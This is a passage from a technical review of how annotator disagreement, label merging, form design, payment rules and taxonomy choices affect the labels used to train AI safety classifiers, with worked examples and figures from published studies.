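Merging three labels reduces an error rate of 20% to about 10%, but reduces one of 40% only to about 35%. The condition for keeping labels separate is therefore easier to meet when annotators are unreliable, and harder to meet when each item has many labels, because merging then removes more errors. Wei and colleagues recommend separate labels when error rates are high or annotators are few.

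Dataset size matters too, because the right-hand side shrinks as N grows. With three labels per item, a 40% error rate and δ set at 5%, the condition can't hold if the dataset has more than about 650 items. Taken literally, the formula would favour majority vote for nearly every safety dataset. But it compares worst-case bounds, which don't always predict which classifier will do better in practice.

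The paper's experiments gave mixed results. Keeping labels separate worked better on two small datasets with six and ten classes, while merging them tended to work better on two datasets with only two classes, the usual format for safety labels. On photographs with three human labels each, where about 18% of the labels were wrong, separate labels gave 89.8% accuracy and majority vote gave 89.5%. The paper treats this as a win for separate labels, but its test gives a p-value of 0.71, so the difference could easily be chance. On photographs with about 50 labels each and a lower error rate, merging was significantly better, by roughly one percentage point.

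Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, make a different assumption about mistakes. In their model, annotators share one underlying rule and become less consistent as items get closer to its boundary. If the developer has correctly modelled how people answer, training on all K labels per item has two advantages:

- **More precise boundary.** The variance of the learned boundary falls in proportion to 1/K, compared with 1/√K for majority vote. Going from 5 to 20 labels per item would cut the variance to a quarter with all labels, but only to a half with majority vote.
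- **Meaningful scores.** A score of 40% means that about 40% of annotators would say "unsafe". Majority-vote training makes scores too extreme, and the problem grows with the number of labels.

If the developer's model of the annotators is wrong, for instance because some are much more erratic than others, extra labels per item do little to make the all-label classifier's boundary more precise. The majority-vote classifier still improves with extra labels, though more slowly than an all-label classifier with a correct model would. Cheng and colleagues conclude that merging labels is worthwhile when a developer can't model annotators' uncertainty correctly.

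The two papers seem to disagree about noise. Cheng and colleagues find that the advantage of using all labels shrinks as labels get noisier, whereas Wei and colleagues favour keeping labels separate when noise is high. The findings probably differ because Wei and colleagues assume that annotators are equally error-prone on easy and hard items of the same class, while Cheng and colleagues assume that they struggle mainly with borderline items. The second assumption seems closer to safety labelling.

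Neither theory covers A and B, because both assume a single correct rule. Majority vote probably does little harm in a prescriptive project with mostly clear items. A developer who wants scores that reflect how many people would object has good reason to keep every label.

### One output per annotator

Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer and then merge the predictions. Davani and colleagues built a classifier with shared layers that process the text and a separate final layer for each annotator. It learns only from the answers each person gave. For a new item, it predicts every annotator's answer and combines the predictions by vote.

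They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 social media posts labelled by 18 annotators, about three per post. The table shows how well each method predicted the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
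|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Shared layers, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

The shared model had the best F1 score, but it caught fewer hateful posts than the majority-vote model. Its gain came from avoiding false alarms, many of them on posts that contained slurs or names of social groups. A developer who worries more about missing hateful posts than about blocking harmless ones might prefer the majority-vote model, or lower the number of predicted votes the shared model needs to flag a post.

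The method also needs many labels from each annotator. On a dataset of Reddit posts labelled for emotion by 82 annotators, it beat majority vote for only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, it beat majority vote for four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

The predicted votes were more useful for finding contested posts. Their variance tracked annotators' actual disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. It averaged 0.170 when the classifier was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, where the maximum for a yes-or-no vote is 0.25.

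Some researchers model groups of annotators who tend to agree, which provides more data per group than there would be per annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this approach outperformed both majority vote and models of individual annotators on several subjective language tasks. It could group A and B together without data on their religion. However, an annotator who often disagrees with both groups would still be placed in one of them, and their distinct views would be lost.

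#### The Learning With Disagreements shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning With Disagreements, a competition that tests both soft labels and predictions of each annotator's label. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so its results apply to safety labels only by analogy.

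Fifteen teams took part. The largest dataset had 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people judged as ironic or not. The winning system predicted individual answers with a 28.9% error rate, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Predicting the split in the votes was easier. The winner's average distance from the true soft label was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a constant guess, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

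Results were much better on a dataset of 500 items judged by the same four people, where the best system's error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the constant guess. But the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which a safety filter wouldn't have for a new message.

The three best teams overall first predicted each annotator's answer, then combined the predictions into soft labels. The winner gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which helped a great deal. Adding demographics made almost no difference, though another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition doesn't show whether these systems can predict the views of new people, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training.

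### Jury learning

A vote over predicted answers still favours whoever is most numerous in the annotator pool. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted votes count. The developer specifies a jury, usually of 12, by traits such as gender, ethnicity or politics. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the item and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

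Suppose the system predicts that 80% of annotators who consider religion important would call the toast unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. A jury of 12 with eight seats for religious annotators would cast an average of 7.6 votes for "unsafe", so the majority would label the reply unsafe. With only two such seats, the average would fall to 4.6 votes and the reply would be labelled safe.

Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on the Kumar toxicity dataset. To predict one person's rating, it combines the text with what it has learned about that person and about others with the same traits. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version that used people's traits but not their individual habits was off by 0.81, so individual habits accounted for most of the improvement. The ordinary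 classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65, close to its error for other groups.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. On average, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data. Compared with an ordinary classifier, they changed 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that also divided the annotators. The comparison did not include a jury with the same make-up as the original annotator pool, so some of the changes may have come from the new prediction method.

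A developer can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by giving women more seats when a comment concerns sexism. But these jurors never see the item or discuss it. The jury's quality also depends on who chooses it, and Gordon and colleagues warn that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier.

### Separating severity from strictness

If a third of the people who judge an item call it unsafe, the item may be fairly harmful or those people may be unusually strict. Item response theory tries to separate these two explanations. It comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* to place comments on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

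They collected labels for 50,070 comments from 11,143 people. Four people judged most comments, and each answered ten questions, for example about insult, violence and genocide. The data therefore has both repeated labels and several labels per judgement, and one formula handles both:

ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator chooses rating k instead of the rating just below it. On the right, θₙ is how hateful comment n is, δᵢ is how hard it is to get a high rating on question i, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching rating k. Annotator j's threshold is αⱼ, which is lower for annotators who flag more readily.

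A yes-or-no version of the model is enough for the toast. In it, the log-odds that annotator j calls the toast unsafe are θ − αⱼ. Suppose we know from other items that A and B flag readily (α = −1) and that C, D and E are average (α = 0). The best estimate of θ makes the expected number of "unsafe" answers equal to the two that were given. This estimate is about −0.83, at which A and B would each say "unsafe" 54% of the time and the others 30%. The model thus discounts A and B's objections without treating them as mistakes.

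Annotators must label some of the same items for their thresholds to be comparable. Each person therefore judged 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set covering the whole scale. The estimates for both comments and annotators had a reliability of 94%, which is enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. A model that predicted the ten answers and converted them into a score had a correlation of 0.843 with the estimated scores, compared with 0.839 for predicting the score directly. The main benefit of predicting the ten answers is therefore that they show why a comment received its score.

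Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators don't need to agree with each other as long as each is consistent. But the model gives each person the same threshold for all subjects. If A and B were strict only about religion, it would underestimate how readily they flag jokes about religion and overestimate it for everything else. The researchers also removed annotators whose answers appeared poor, judging this partly by how badly the answers fitted the model. This could exclude people with unusual but sincere views.

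### A middle class for contested items

Some safety classifiers have a third label between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't always represent disagreement between people. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications might have different policies on it. The team trained the classifier on about 1.19 million examples. Qwen models voted on the labels of unlabelled data, using a small set of human labels as a reference.

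Few examples had a "controversial" label, so the team created more in three steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became strict and the other lenient.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not seen. Where the two disagreed, the example became "controversial".

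The report is inconsistent about which mix produced the strict model, but the method is the same either way. Another round of training, with a larger model as the teacher, then corrected some of the labels.

The class therefore identifies examples close to a classifier's decision boundary. Some of these examples will also divide people, but annotators of different religions or ages could still disagree about an item that every model labels the same way. The paper does not test how well the class matches human disagreement.

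Developers can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The choice of mode affects the largest version's F1 scores.

| Test set of English prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average over all seven test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

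The paper's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing classifier, PolyGuard. The 90.0 average is realistic only for developers who know in advance which mode fits their policy.

In the Aegis datasets, human annotators assign the "Needs Caution" label. Ghosh and colleagues added it so that annotators would not have to call ambiguous content unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026) calls the two Aegis classifiers "Defensive" and "Permissive", which correspond to Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. However, "Needs Caution" records one person's doubt. The five people who judged the toast might all be certain of their answers, in which case none of them would choose it. A project that wants a class for human disagreement could define it from the votes, for example as items that 30–70%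 of annotators call unsafe, although with only a few votes per item, many would be misclassified.

### A filter still has to give one answer

A common objection is that a deployed filter must either block the toast or let it through, so keeping the votes separate during training may seem pointless. Davani's classifier partly illustrates the problem, because it predicts each annotator's answer and then takes a majority vote, which A and B could lose again.

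One reply is that different products can make different decisions from the same score. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes how commercial moderation services such as those from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon compare a risk score with a preset threshold. If the toast scores 0.4, a children's homework helper could block it by setting the threshold at 0.2, while a comedy-writing tool could allow it by setting the threshold at 0.7. This works best if the score reflects how many people would object, and Cheng's results suggest that majority-vote training distorts the score. Products can also send uncertain cases to a human moderator, as Davani and colleagues recommend when the predicted votes are split.

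Users can sometimes set the policy themselves. *TRACE* (2026) lists a safety model from OpenAI that applies a policy written by the user, and one from Alibaba, YuFeng-XGuard, that accepts user-defined categories of risk. User settings work well when the person choosing them is also the one who might be offended, but poorly for threats and harassment, because the target doesn't control the sender's settings.

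When a decision has to be the same for everyone, the strongest reply is an openly chosen jury. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try alternatives. People could then challenge the choice, much as lawyers in US courts can object to the exclusion of a juror. They also warn that a company might use a jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. A published jury can still be unfair, but a majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, and outsiders usually can't see who those people are.

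Someone must eventually decide whose views count, but they don't have to do so before training. A developer who merges the labels before training can change that decision only by going back to the original answers, if they still exist.

### Releasing annotator-level labels

Users of a published dataset can calculate a majority vote or a soft label from the annotators' separate labels, but they can't recover the separate labels from a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that datasets should include the separate labels as a rule, since users can always clean them later.

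Soft labels require only the votes, but Dawid–Skene, per-annotator models and item response theory also require consistent annotator IDs to link each person's answers. Choosing juries by demographic group requires annotators' personal details as well. Leonardelli and colleagues published all three for the 2025 competition, with the personal details in a separate file.

Privacy is the main argument against full release. Someone could combine an annotator's age, ethnicity and sexual orientation with other records to work out who they are. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this risk when collecting the data. Where the risk is too high, a project can release each annotator's answers under a random ID, without the demographics. Outsiders could then use every method described here except juries chosen by group. However, even an anonymous record of someone's answers can reveal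 something about their beliefs.

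## Why subcategories of harm are poorly labelled

Every method of merging labels depends on the labels that annotators gave. If five people read a hateful message that also contains a threat, and all five tick only "hate", no voting rule or statistical model can recover the threat from their answers. A subcategory such as threats within hateful content may also be so rare that a project finds few examples of it, or it may be missing from the taxonomy.

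Researchers have tested some of the likely causes of poor subcategory labels in studies of harmful content. The others are inferences from survey research or from the way projects score their annotators.

| Possible cause | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| A "yes" leads to more work | Survey experiments, and a labelling experiment on company emissions |
| The layout of the form discourages marks | Experiments on hate speech and offensive language |
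| Pay per item rewards speed | Inferred, partly from a study of survey interviewers |
| Quality checks reward the most common answer | Inferred from how the checks work |
| Some harms are very rare | OpenAI's counts from customer prompts |
| Broad categories give better agreement figures | The effect on agreement is documented; the motive is inferred |
| Taxonomies cover some harms in more detail than others | A comparison of published taxonomies |

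The experiments on hate speech compare how many marks annotators made on different forms. The experiments had no independent record of which harms were present, so they can't show how many harms the annotators left unmarked.

### The cost of an extra mark

When a contractor pays a fixed sum per item, annotators earn less per hour if they take time to consider a second category. For example, if judging an item and ticking one category takes 30 seconds, and considering a second takes another 10, an annotator who always considers the second finishes 90 items an hour instead of 120 and earns 25% less. The second tick often doesn't change the main label either. Under the BeaverTails rule, for example, one category of harm is enough to make a reply unsafe.

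Annotators have a stronger incentive to skip if answering "harmful" leads to more questions, perhaps about the subcategory, severity and target, while "harmless" leads straight to the next item. Survey researchers have studied this question design for years, and they call false answers that people give to shorten a questionnaire "motivated misreporting".

Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, give an example from a survey about work. "Have you ever held a full-time job?" is a filter question, because a "yes" leads to follow-up questions about dates, hours and industry. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each "yes", so people soon learn that "yes" means more work. In the grouped format, people answer all the filter questions before they see any follow-ups. The researchers compared the two formats in four datasets in which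 people had been assigned to a format at random.

| Survey | People | Follow-ups per "yes" | "Yes" answers, grouped | "Yes" answers, interleafed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, online, April 2012 | 3,767 | 2 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Netherlands, online, May 2012 | 3,601 | 2 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
| US, face to face, 2013 | 304 | Up to 6 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 4 | 42.4% | 37.9% |

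(The paper's own table has the two formats the wrong way round, but its text and regression results agree on the direction shown here.)

The interleafed format produced fewer "yes" answers every time, though the gap in the small US survey could be due to chance (p = 0.066). Bach and colleagues expected a larger effect among people who had been reluctant to take part, but found little evidence of this. If annotators behave similarly, screening out the least willing candidates would not solve the problem.

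Fewer "yes" answers don't prove that anyone answered falsely, because some people tend to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question, and the grouped format might encourage that habit. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* by comparing answers from a telephone survey with administrative records. They found strong support for misreporting, although it did not always occur, and less support for a habit of saying "yes".

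The grouped format has its own problems. In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) found that the gap between the formats grew with the number of filter questions and the difficulty of the follow-ups. But they found no evidence that grouping made the filter answers more accurate, and people left more follow-ups unanswered when the questions were grouped. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, from the US Census Bureau, suggests that grouping may also be more mentally tiring.

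Annotators seem likely to take the same shortcut on a form with 14 harm categories and follow-ups for each one. They fill in the form hundreds of times, so they have more chances to discover the shortcut than someone who takes a survey once. But they work under supervision and describe other people's words rather than their own lives, so the effect may not be the same size.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewed companies' carbon emissions figures that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer figures when flagging an error also required them to enter the right value. This shows that extra work can discourage people from marking errors in a labelling task, though the task was unrelated to harm.

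Beck also found that annotators became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Misreporting could cause this, but so could tiredness or getting used to the content. Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2015), in *Motivated misreporting*, say that a similar decline in diary and repeated surveys may come from people trying to save effort, but that nobody has yet shown this.

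#### Paying by time

One remedy is to pay annotators for their time, so that a careful answer doesn't lower their hourly earnings. The best support for this comes from a study of interviewers, *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?* (Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman, 2015). In the German survey it analysed, some interviewers earned an hourly wage and others a fee per completed case. As they gained experience, the hourly-paid interviewers collected more "yes" answers and those paid per case collected fewer. But the hourly-paid group also worked by telephone under closer monitoring, while the others visited people in person, so the difference may not come from pay.

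Under hourly pay, annotators don't lose money by taking the time to mark a second harm, but they still have no incentive to look for one. Wang and colleagues' study of AI-generated images suggests that people can also miss a second harm when they aren't trying to save time, because nudity distracts them from a stereotype in the same picture.

### How the form changes the labels

Experiments on hate speech show more directly that the layout of a form affects the labels. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Some saw both questions on one screen, and others saw them on separate screens. The results below are from the experiment as quoted in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023).

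| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

In the figures Kern and colleagues quote, both hate speech and offensive language labels were less common when offensive language came first, with hate speech labels lower by about 7 percentage points. These figures don't support their statement that switching the order had the converse effect, which would mean that offensive language was labelled more often when it came first.

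Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to test whether such differences carry over to trained models. They randomly assigned 917 US annotators to one of five forms. Each person judged up to 50 tweets, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per form.

| Form | Marked as offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
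| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

"Tick all that apply" produced the fewest marks in both categories, and its rate for hate speech was a fifth lower than the highest. Kern and colleagues suspect that this form is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Their annotators earned a fixed hourly wage, so pay per item can't explain the lower numbers.

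The order of the categories also affected labelling. Annotators marked fewer tweets as hate speech when that category came second, whether they judged both categories tweet by tweet or went through all their tweets once for each category. They marked fewer tweets as offensive only when they had already gone through all their tweets for hate speech. The researchers suggest that people were tired by the second round. A harm subcategory near the bottom of a long list could be marked less often for the same reason, although this experiment had only two categories, both broad.

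The researchers trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each form and tested them on labels from all five forms combined. For offensive language, classifiers trained on "tick all that apply" labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2–80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the differences were small, and the "tick all that apply" classifiers ranked fourth of five on balanced accuracy but first on another standard measure. Classifiers also tend to score higher on the combined test when their form's labels resemble those from the other forms, so a lower score doesn't prove that the "tick all that apply" labels were worse.

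#### Three ways to record several harms

| Form | Advantage | Problem for subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Tick all that apply | Quick, and allows any number of harms | An empty box may mean that the harm is absent or that the annotator didn't consider it |
| Yes or no for each category | "No" takes as much effort as "yes", and every category gets an answer | Slow with a long list, and annotators may click "no" all the way down |
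| Required main category, optional second | Every harmful item gets at least one category | Annotators can skip the second, and there is no room for a third |

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) labelled harmful videos with a main category and an optional second one. Two native speakers in each of France, Italy and Sweden judged a total of 300 videos against 13 categories. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on whether a video was harmful 80.3% of the time (kappa 0.54). If both annotators called a video harmful but chose different main categories, the researchers kept both categories.

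That rule preserves information, but it mixes the two meanings of "multiple labels per sample". If a video has two categories in the final data, one annotator may have chosen both, or two annotators may have each chosen a different one. Telling these cases apart requires each annotator's individual labels.

The audit also shows that results can look much worse at the level of categories. The best AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), agreed with the final human labels that 52 of the videos were harmful. It chose the same main category for only 15 of them (29%), or 28 (54%) when a match with the second category also counted. Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content, but a strict count treats these the same as mismatches between unrelated categories, such as nudity and gambling.

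Adding more annotators per item won't necessarily restore missing subcategories. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of ticking a real second harm, a majority vote would record it 22% of the time with three annotators and only 2% of the time with 25. Recording the harm if any of the three ticked it would raise the figure to 66%, but would also record every careless tick. A project could use this looser rule to choose items for an expert to check, and keep majority vote for the overall safe-or-unsafe label.

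### Quality checks that reward the expected answer

To find careless annotators, projects insert check questions and compare each person's answers with everyone else's, then remove people who stand out. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course on labelling, recommends that annotators pass a test with known answers before they start and that projects monitor agreement during the work. These precautions are sensible, but they can make the labels for rare subcategories worse.

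Check questions may never test a rare subcategory. If one prompt in 2,500 concerned self-harm, 50 check questions drawn at random from ordinary prompts would have about a 2% chance of including any on self-harm, so an annotator who had never read the self-harm rules would almost certainly pass.

An agreement score has a similar weakness. If 5% of the items in a batch contain a threat, two annotators who each notice 80% of the threats and never tick the threat box by mistake would agree about that box on 98.4% of items. Someone who never ticked it would agree with either of them on 96% of items and would easily meet a 90% requirement like the one in BeaverTails.

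A bonus for matching other annotators can reward insincere answers. Suppose an annotator is sure that a message contains a veiled threat but expects only 30% of colleagues to notice it. Ticking the threat box has a 30% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 70% for leaving it empty, so an annotator who wants the money should answer as they expect the majority to. Removing outliers adds to the pressure to conform, because someone who recognises coded insults that others miss will tick boxes unusually often and may be removed.

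A project can reduce these problems by choosing check questions from every subcategory and scoring each subcategory separately. It can also have an expert read some of an outlier's unusual marks before removing that annotator. None of the experiments on labelling forms tested how annotators respond to agreement bonuses, so the size of the bonuses' effect on harm labels is uncertain.

#### Payment rules for sincere answers

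Economists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that reward sincere answers even when nobody knows the right one. A related method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. A person who gives answer k receives

score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j, and α sets how much accurate predictions count. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second is highest when the person's predictions exactly match the actual shares.

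For example, if 20% of annotators tick "threat" when the average prediction was 10%, a tick scores ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69. Leaving the box empty scores ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12, even though most people left it empty. Annotators score better by answering honestly because people treat their own reaction as evidence of how others will react. Someone who notices a threat therefore expects more ticks than other people do, and has reason to think that the average prediction will be too low.

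The method suits a survey of hundreds of people better than a typical labelling project. With three labels per item, the shares are too rough to be useful, and asking for a prediction in every category would double the number of questions. The theory also assumes that people start from similar beliefs about how common each answer is.

A simpler form of peer prediction, based on work by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, needs only the labels. In outline, annotators earn a point if their answer matches a colleague's answer on the same item, minus the share of other items on which the colleague gave that answer. In the example of the veiled threat, suppose the colleague ticks "threat" on 4% of items overall. The expected scores are then:

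- tick the box: 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26
- leave it empty: 0.70 − 0.96 = −0.26

Ticking the box sincerely is now the better choice, and an annotator who never ticks it earns nothing on average. The calculation resembles the numerator of kappa.

Annotators could still exploit this rule by agreeing to tick "threat" whenever a message contains the word "kill". The rule would also penalise them for reporting a threat that almost no colleague would recognise, even though a diverse annotator pool should contribute that kind of knowledge. And if all the annotators share the same misreading of the policy, both methods will reward it.

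### Why rare harms are expensive to collect

Some subcategories of harm are so rare that a random sample gives even perfect annotators few examples to label. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled customer prompts, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At those rates, annotators would have to read about 2.5 million randomly sampled prompts to find 1,000 examples of self-harm, and about 5.9 million to find 1,000 hateful threats.

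Annotators' mistakes matter more when a harm is this rare. A million random prompts would contain about 170 hateful threats. If annotators caught all of them but also wrongly labelled one in every thousand other prompts as a hateful threat, they would add about 1,000 false examples. Only about 15% of the prompts with that label would then be hateful threats.

To find more examples of rare harms, OpenAI mainly used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. This found up to 22 times as many examples. If the gain for self-harm had been the full 22 times, people would have needed to label about 114,000 prompts to find 1,000 examples, instead of 2.5 million. The classifier's performance also improved up to tenfold for some rare categories.

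Active learning depends on a classifier that can already recognise the harm to some extent. It is likely to find more threats like the known ones, but the classifier may give a low score to a threat in unfamiliar slang. The items that OpenAI still chose at random could reveal new kinds of threat, but at 0.017% they will contain very few.

#### Synthetic examples

Developers can also ask an AI model to write the missing examples. OpenAI's template for self-harm specified details such as the type of injury, the narrator's age, the kind of text and a word to include, which the team varied to get different results. For subcategories still short of examples after several rounds of active learning, the team showed the model some real examples and sent the new texts it wrote for labelling. Markov and colleagues report a clear improvement from this but give no figure.

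More data did not make up for poor labels. The team also generated a synthetic set twice the size of its existing training data and labelled each text according to what the prompt had requested, but adding that set made the classifier worse.

Synthetic examples can also distort a test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) describes a benchmark for safety classifiers in which 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts came from a model based on one by the French company Mistral. Another Mistral model, tested as a classifier, detected 97% of the harmful prompts and beat every other classifier by a wide margin. When an unrelated model reworded the synthetic prompts, the Mistral classifier's score fell to 94%, apparently because it had been responding to the related model's style. The other classifiers' scores barely changed. This distortion matters most for the rarest harms, because developers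 rely most on synthetic text for them.

### Why dataset makers keep categories broad

Splitting a category into subcategories usually lowers the agreement figure that a dataset's users see first. Two annotators may agree that 90 of 100 messages are hateful but choose the same subcategory for only 60 of them. In SalamahBench, agreement on the same labels fell when the researchers counted three possible answers about safety instead of two. A dataset maker who wants a high figure therefore has a reason to merge subcategories or report agreement only for "safe" and "unsafe". This motive is plausible but undocumented, and limited data or money could lead to the same choice.

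Markov and colleagues argue the opposite, that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement. They give no before-and-after figures, but their subcategory for quoted hate speech suggests how this might work. Annotators who would otherwise have disagreed over whether a quoted insult was "hateful" could put it in that subcategory. OpenAI also tried to make its categories and subcategories as mutually exclusive as possible, so choosing a severity level was more like completing the main judgement than looking for another harm.

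Both arguments can be right. Subcategories help if they settle a question that annotators would otherwise answer differently, and they hurt if they add a distinction that annotators can't make reliably. A pilot can show which is happening. If annotators disagree about the subcategory but agree more than they did without subcategories on whether the item breaks the policy, the finer scheme is still useful.

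#### Gaps in the taxonomies

Waibl and colleagues reviewed existing taxonomies before building their benchmark and found none that suited it. Some had more than 50 categories, while others left out important harms. Some had several categories for cyberattacks but grouped assault, drug offences and harassment into one. If a classifier did badly on harassment, the score for that combined category might not show it.

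Buyers, platforms and lawmakers influence what a taxonomy covers. Markov and colleagues mention customers who want control over content to protect their brands, and one of OpenAI's sexual-content subcategories broadly follows US law. Saffari and Pierri based their 13 categories on TikTok's rules. Three of the 11 categories in BELLS-O come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These choices are reasonable for their purposes, but a harm that no customer or regulator asks about may never get its own category.

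BELLS-O corrects some of the imbalance by including 100 prompts for each category. However, it has no subcategories, and "illegal activities" covers trafficking, financial crime and any other offence that doesn't fit elsewhere. "Sexual content" combines pornography with intimate images shared without consent, though a developer might want to treat the two very differently. A classifier that caught all the pornography but none of the non-consensual images could still score well if most of the 100 prompts concerned pornography.

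The researchers also had too few existing examples for two categories, harm to minors and "integrity and quality" (which covers plagiarism, fake credentials and spam), so they added more synthetic prompts. For ethical reasons, they wrote no examples of harm to minors by hand. The test data may therefore be least varied for some of the most serious harms.

### Auditing each subcategory separately

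Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well rare harms are labelled, so OpenAI audited each category separately. For each one, auditors checked 10 random items that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier had given a probability above 50%. Auditors can find false alarms in the first group and harms that annotators missed in the second.

The auditors' answers served as the gold labels for an F1 score. Here is an invented audit of hateful threats:

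| Sample | Auditors' finding | Annotators' marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items that annotators marked as threats | 8 are threats | 8 right, 2 wrong |
| 10 items that the classifier suspected | 6 are threats | 3 found, 3 missed |

The annotators marked 11 threats correctly, raised 2 false alarms and missed 3 threats. Their F1 score is 2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 2 + 3), or 0.81. Markov and colleagues say that separate scores made it easier to see which category had a problem and to retrain annotators on it.

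A sample of 10 can reveal a serious problem but is too small to measure it precisely. If 8 of 10 marks are right, the true share of correct marks could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. Combining several weeks of audits would narrow the range if the policy had not changed in the meantime.

OpenAI also looked for labelling mistakes by splitting its training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to check the other half. Auditors reviewed a sample of the items on which the model and the existing label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items.

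Both methods rely on a classifier to find the harms annotators missed. If annotators have consistently overlooked veiled threats, a classifier trained on their labels will probably overlook them too, and the audit score will be too high. A project could avoid this by asking experts to search a random sample of messages already marked as hateful, without seeing which ones the annotators or the classifier had marked as threats. If the experts found 40 threats and the annotators had marked 22 of them, the labels would be missing about 45% of the subcategory.

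## More items or more labels per item

Labelling N items K times each takes N × K labels. With a budget of 12,000 labels, a team could label 12,000 items once, 4,000 items three times or 600 items 20 times. More items cover more kinds of harm and more ways of wording them. More labels per item make a majority vote more reliable and show how annotators are divided on the item.

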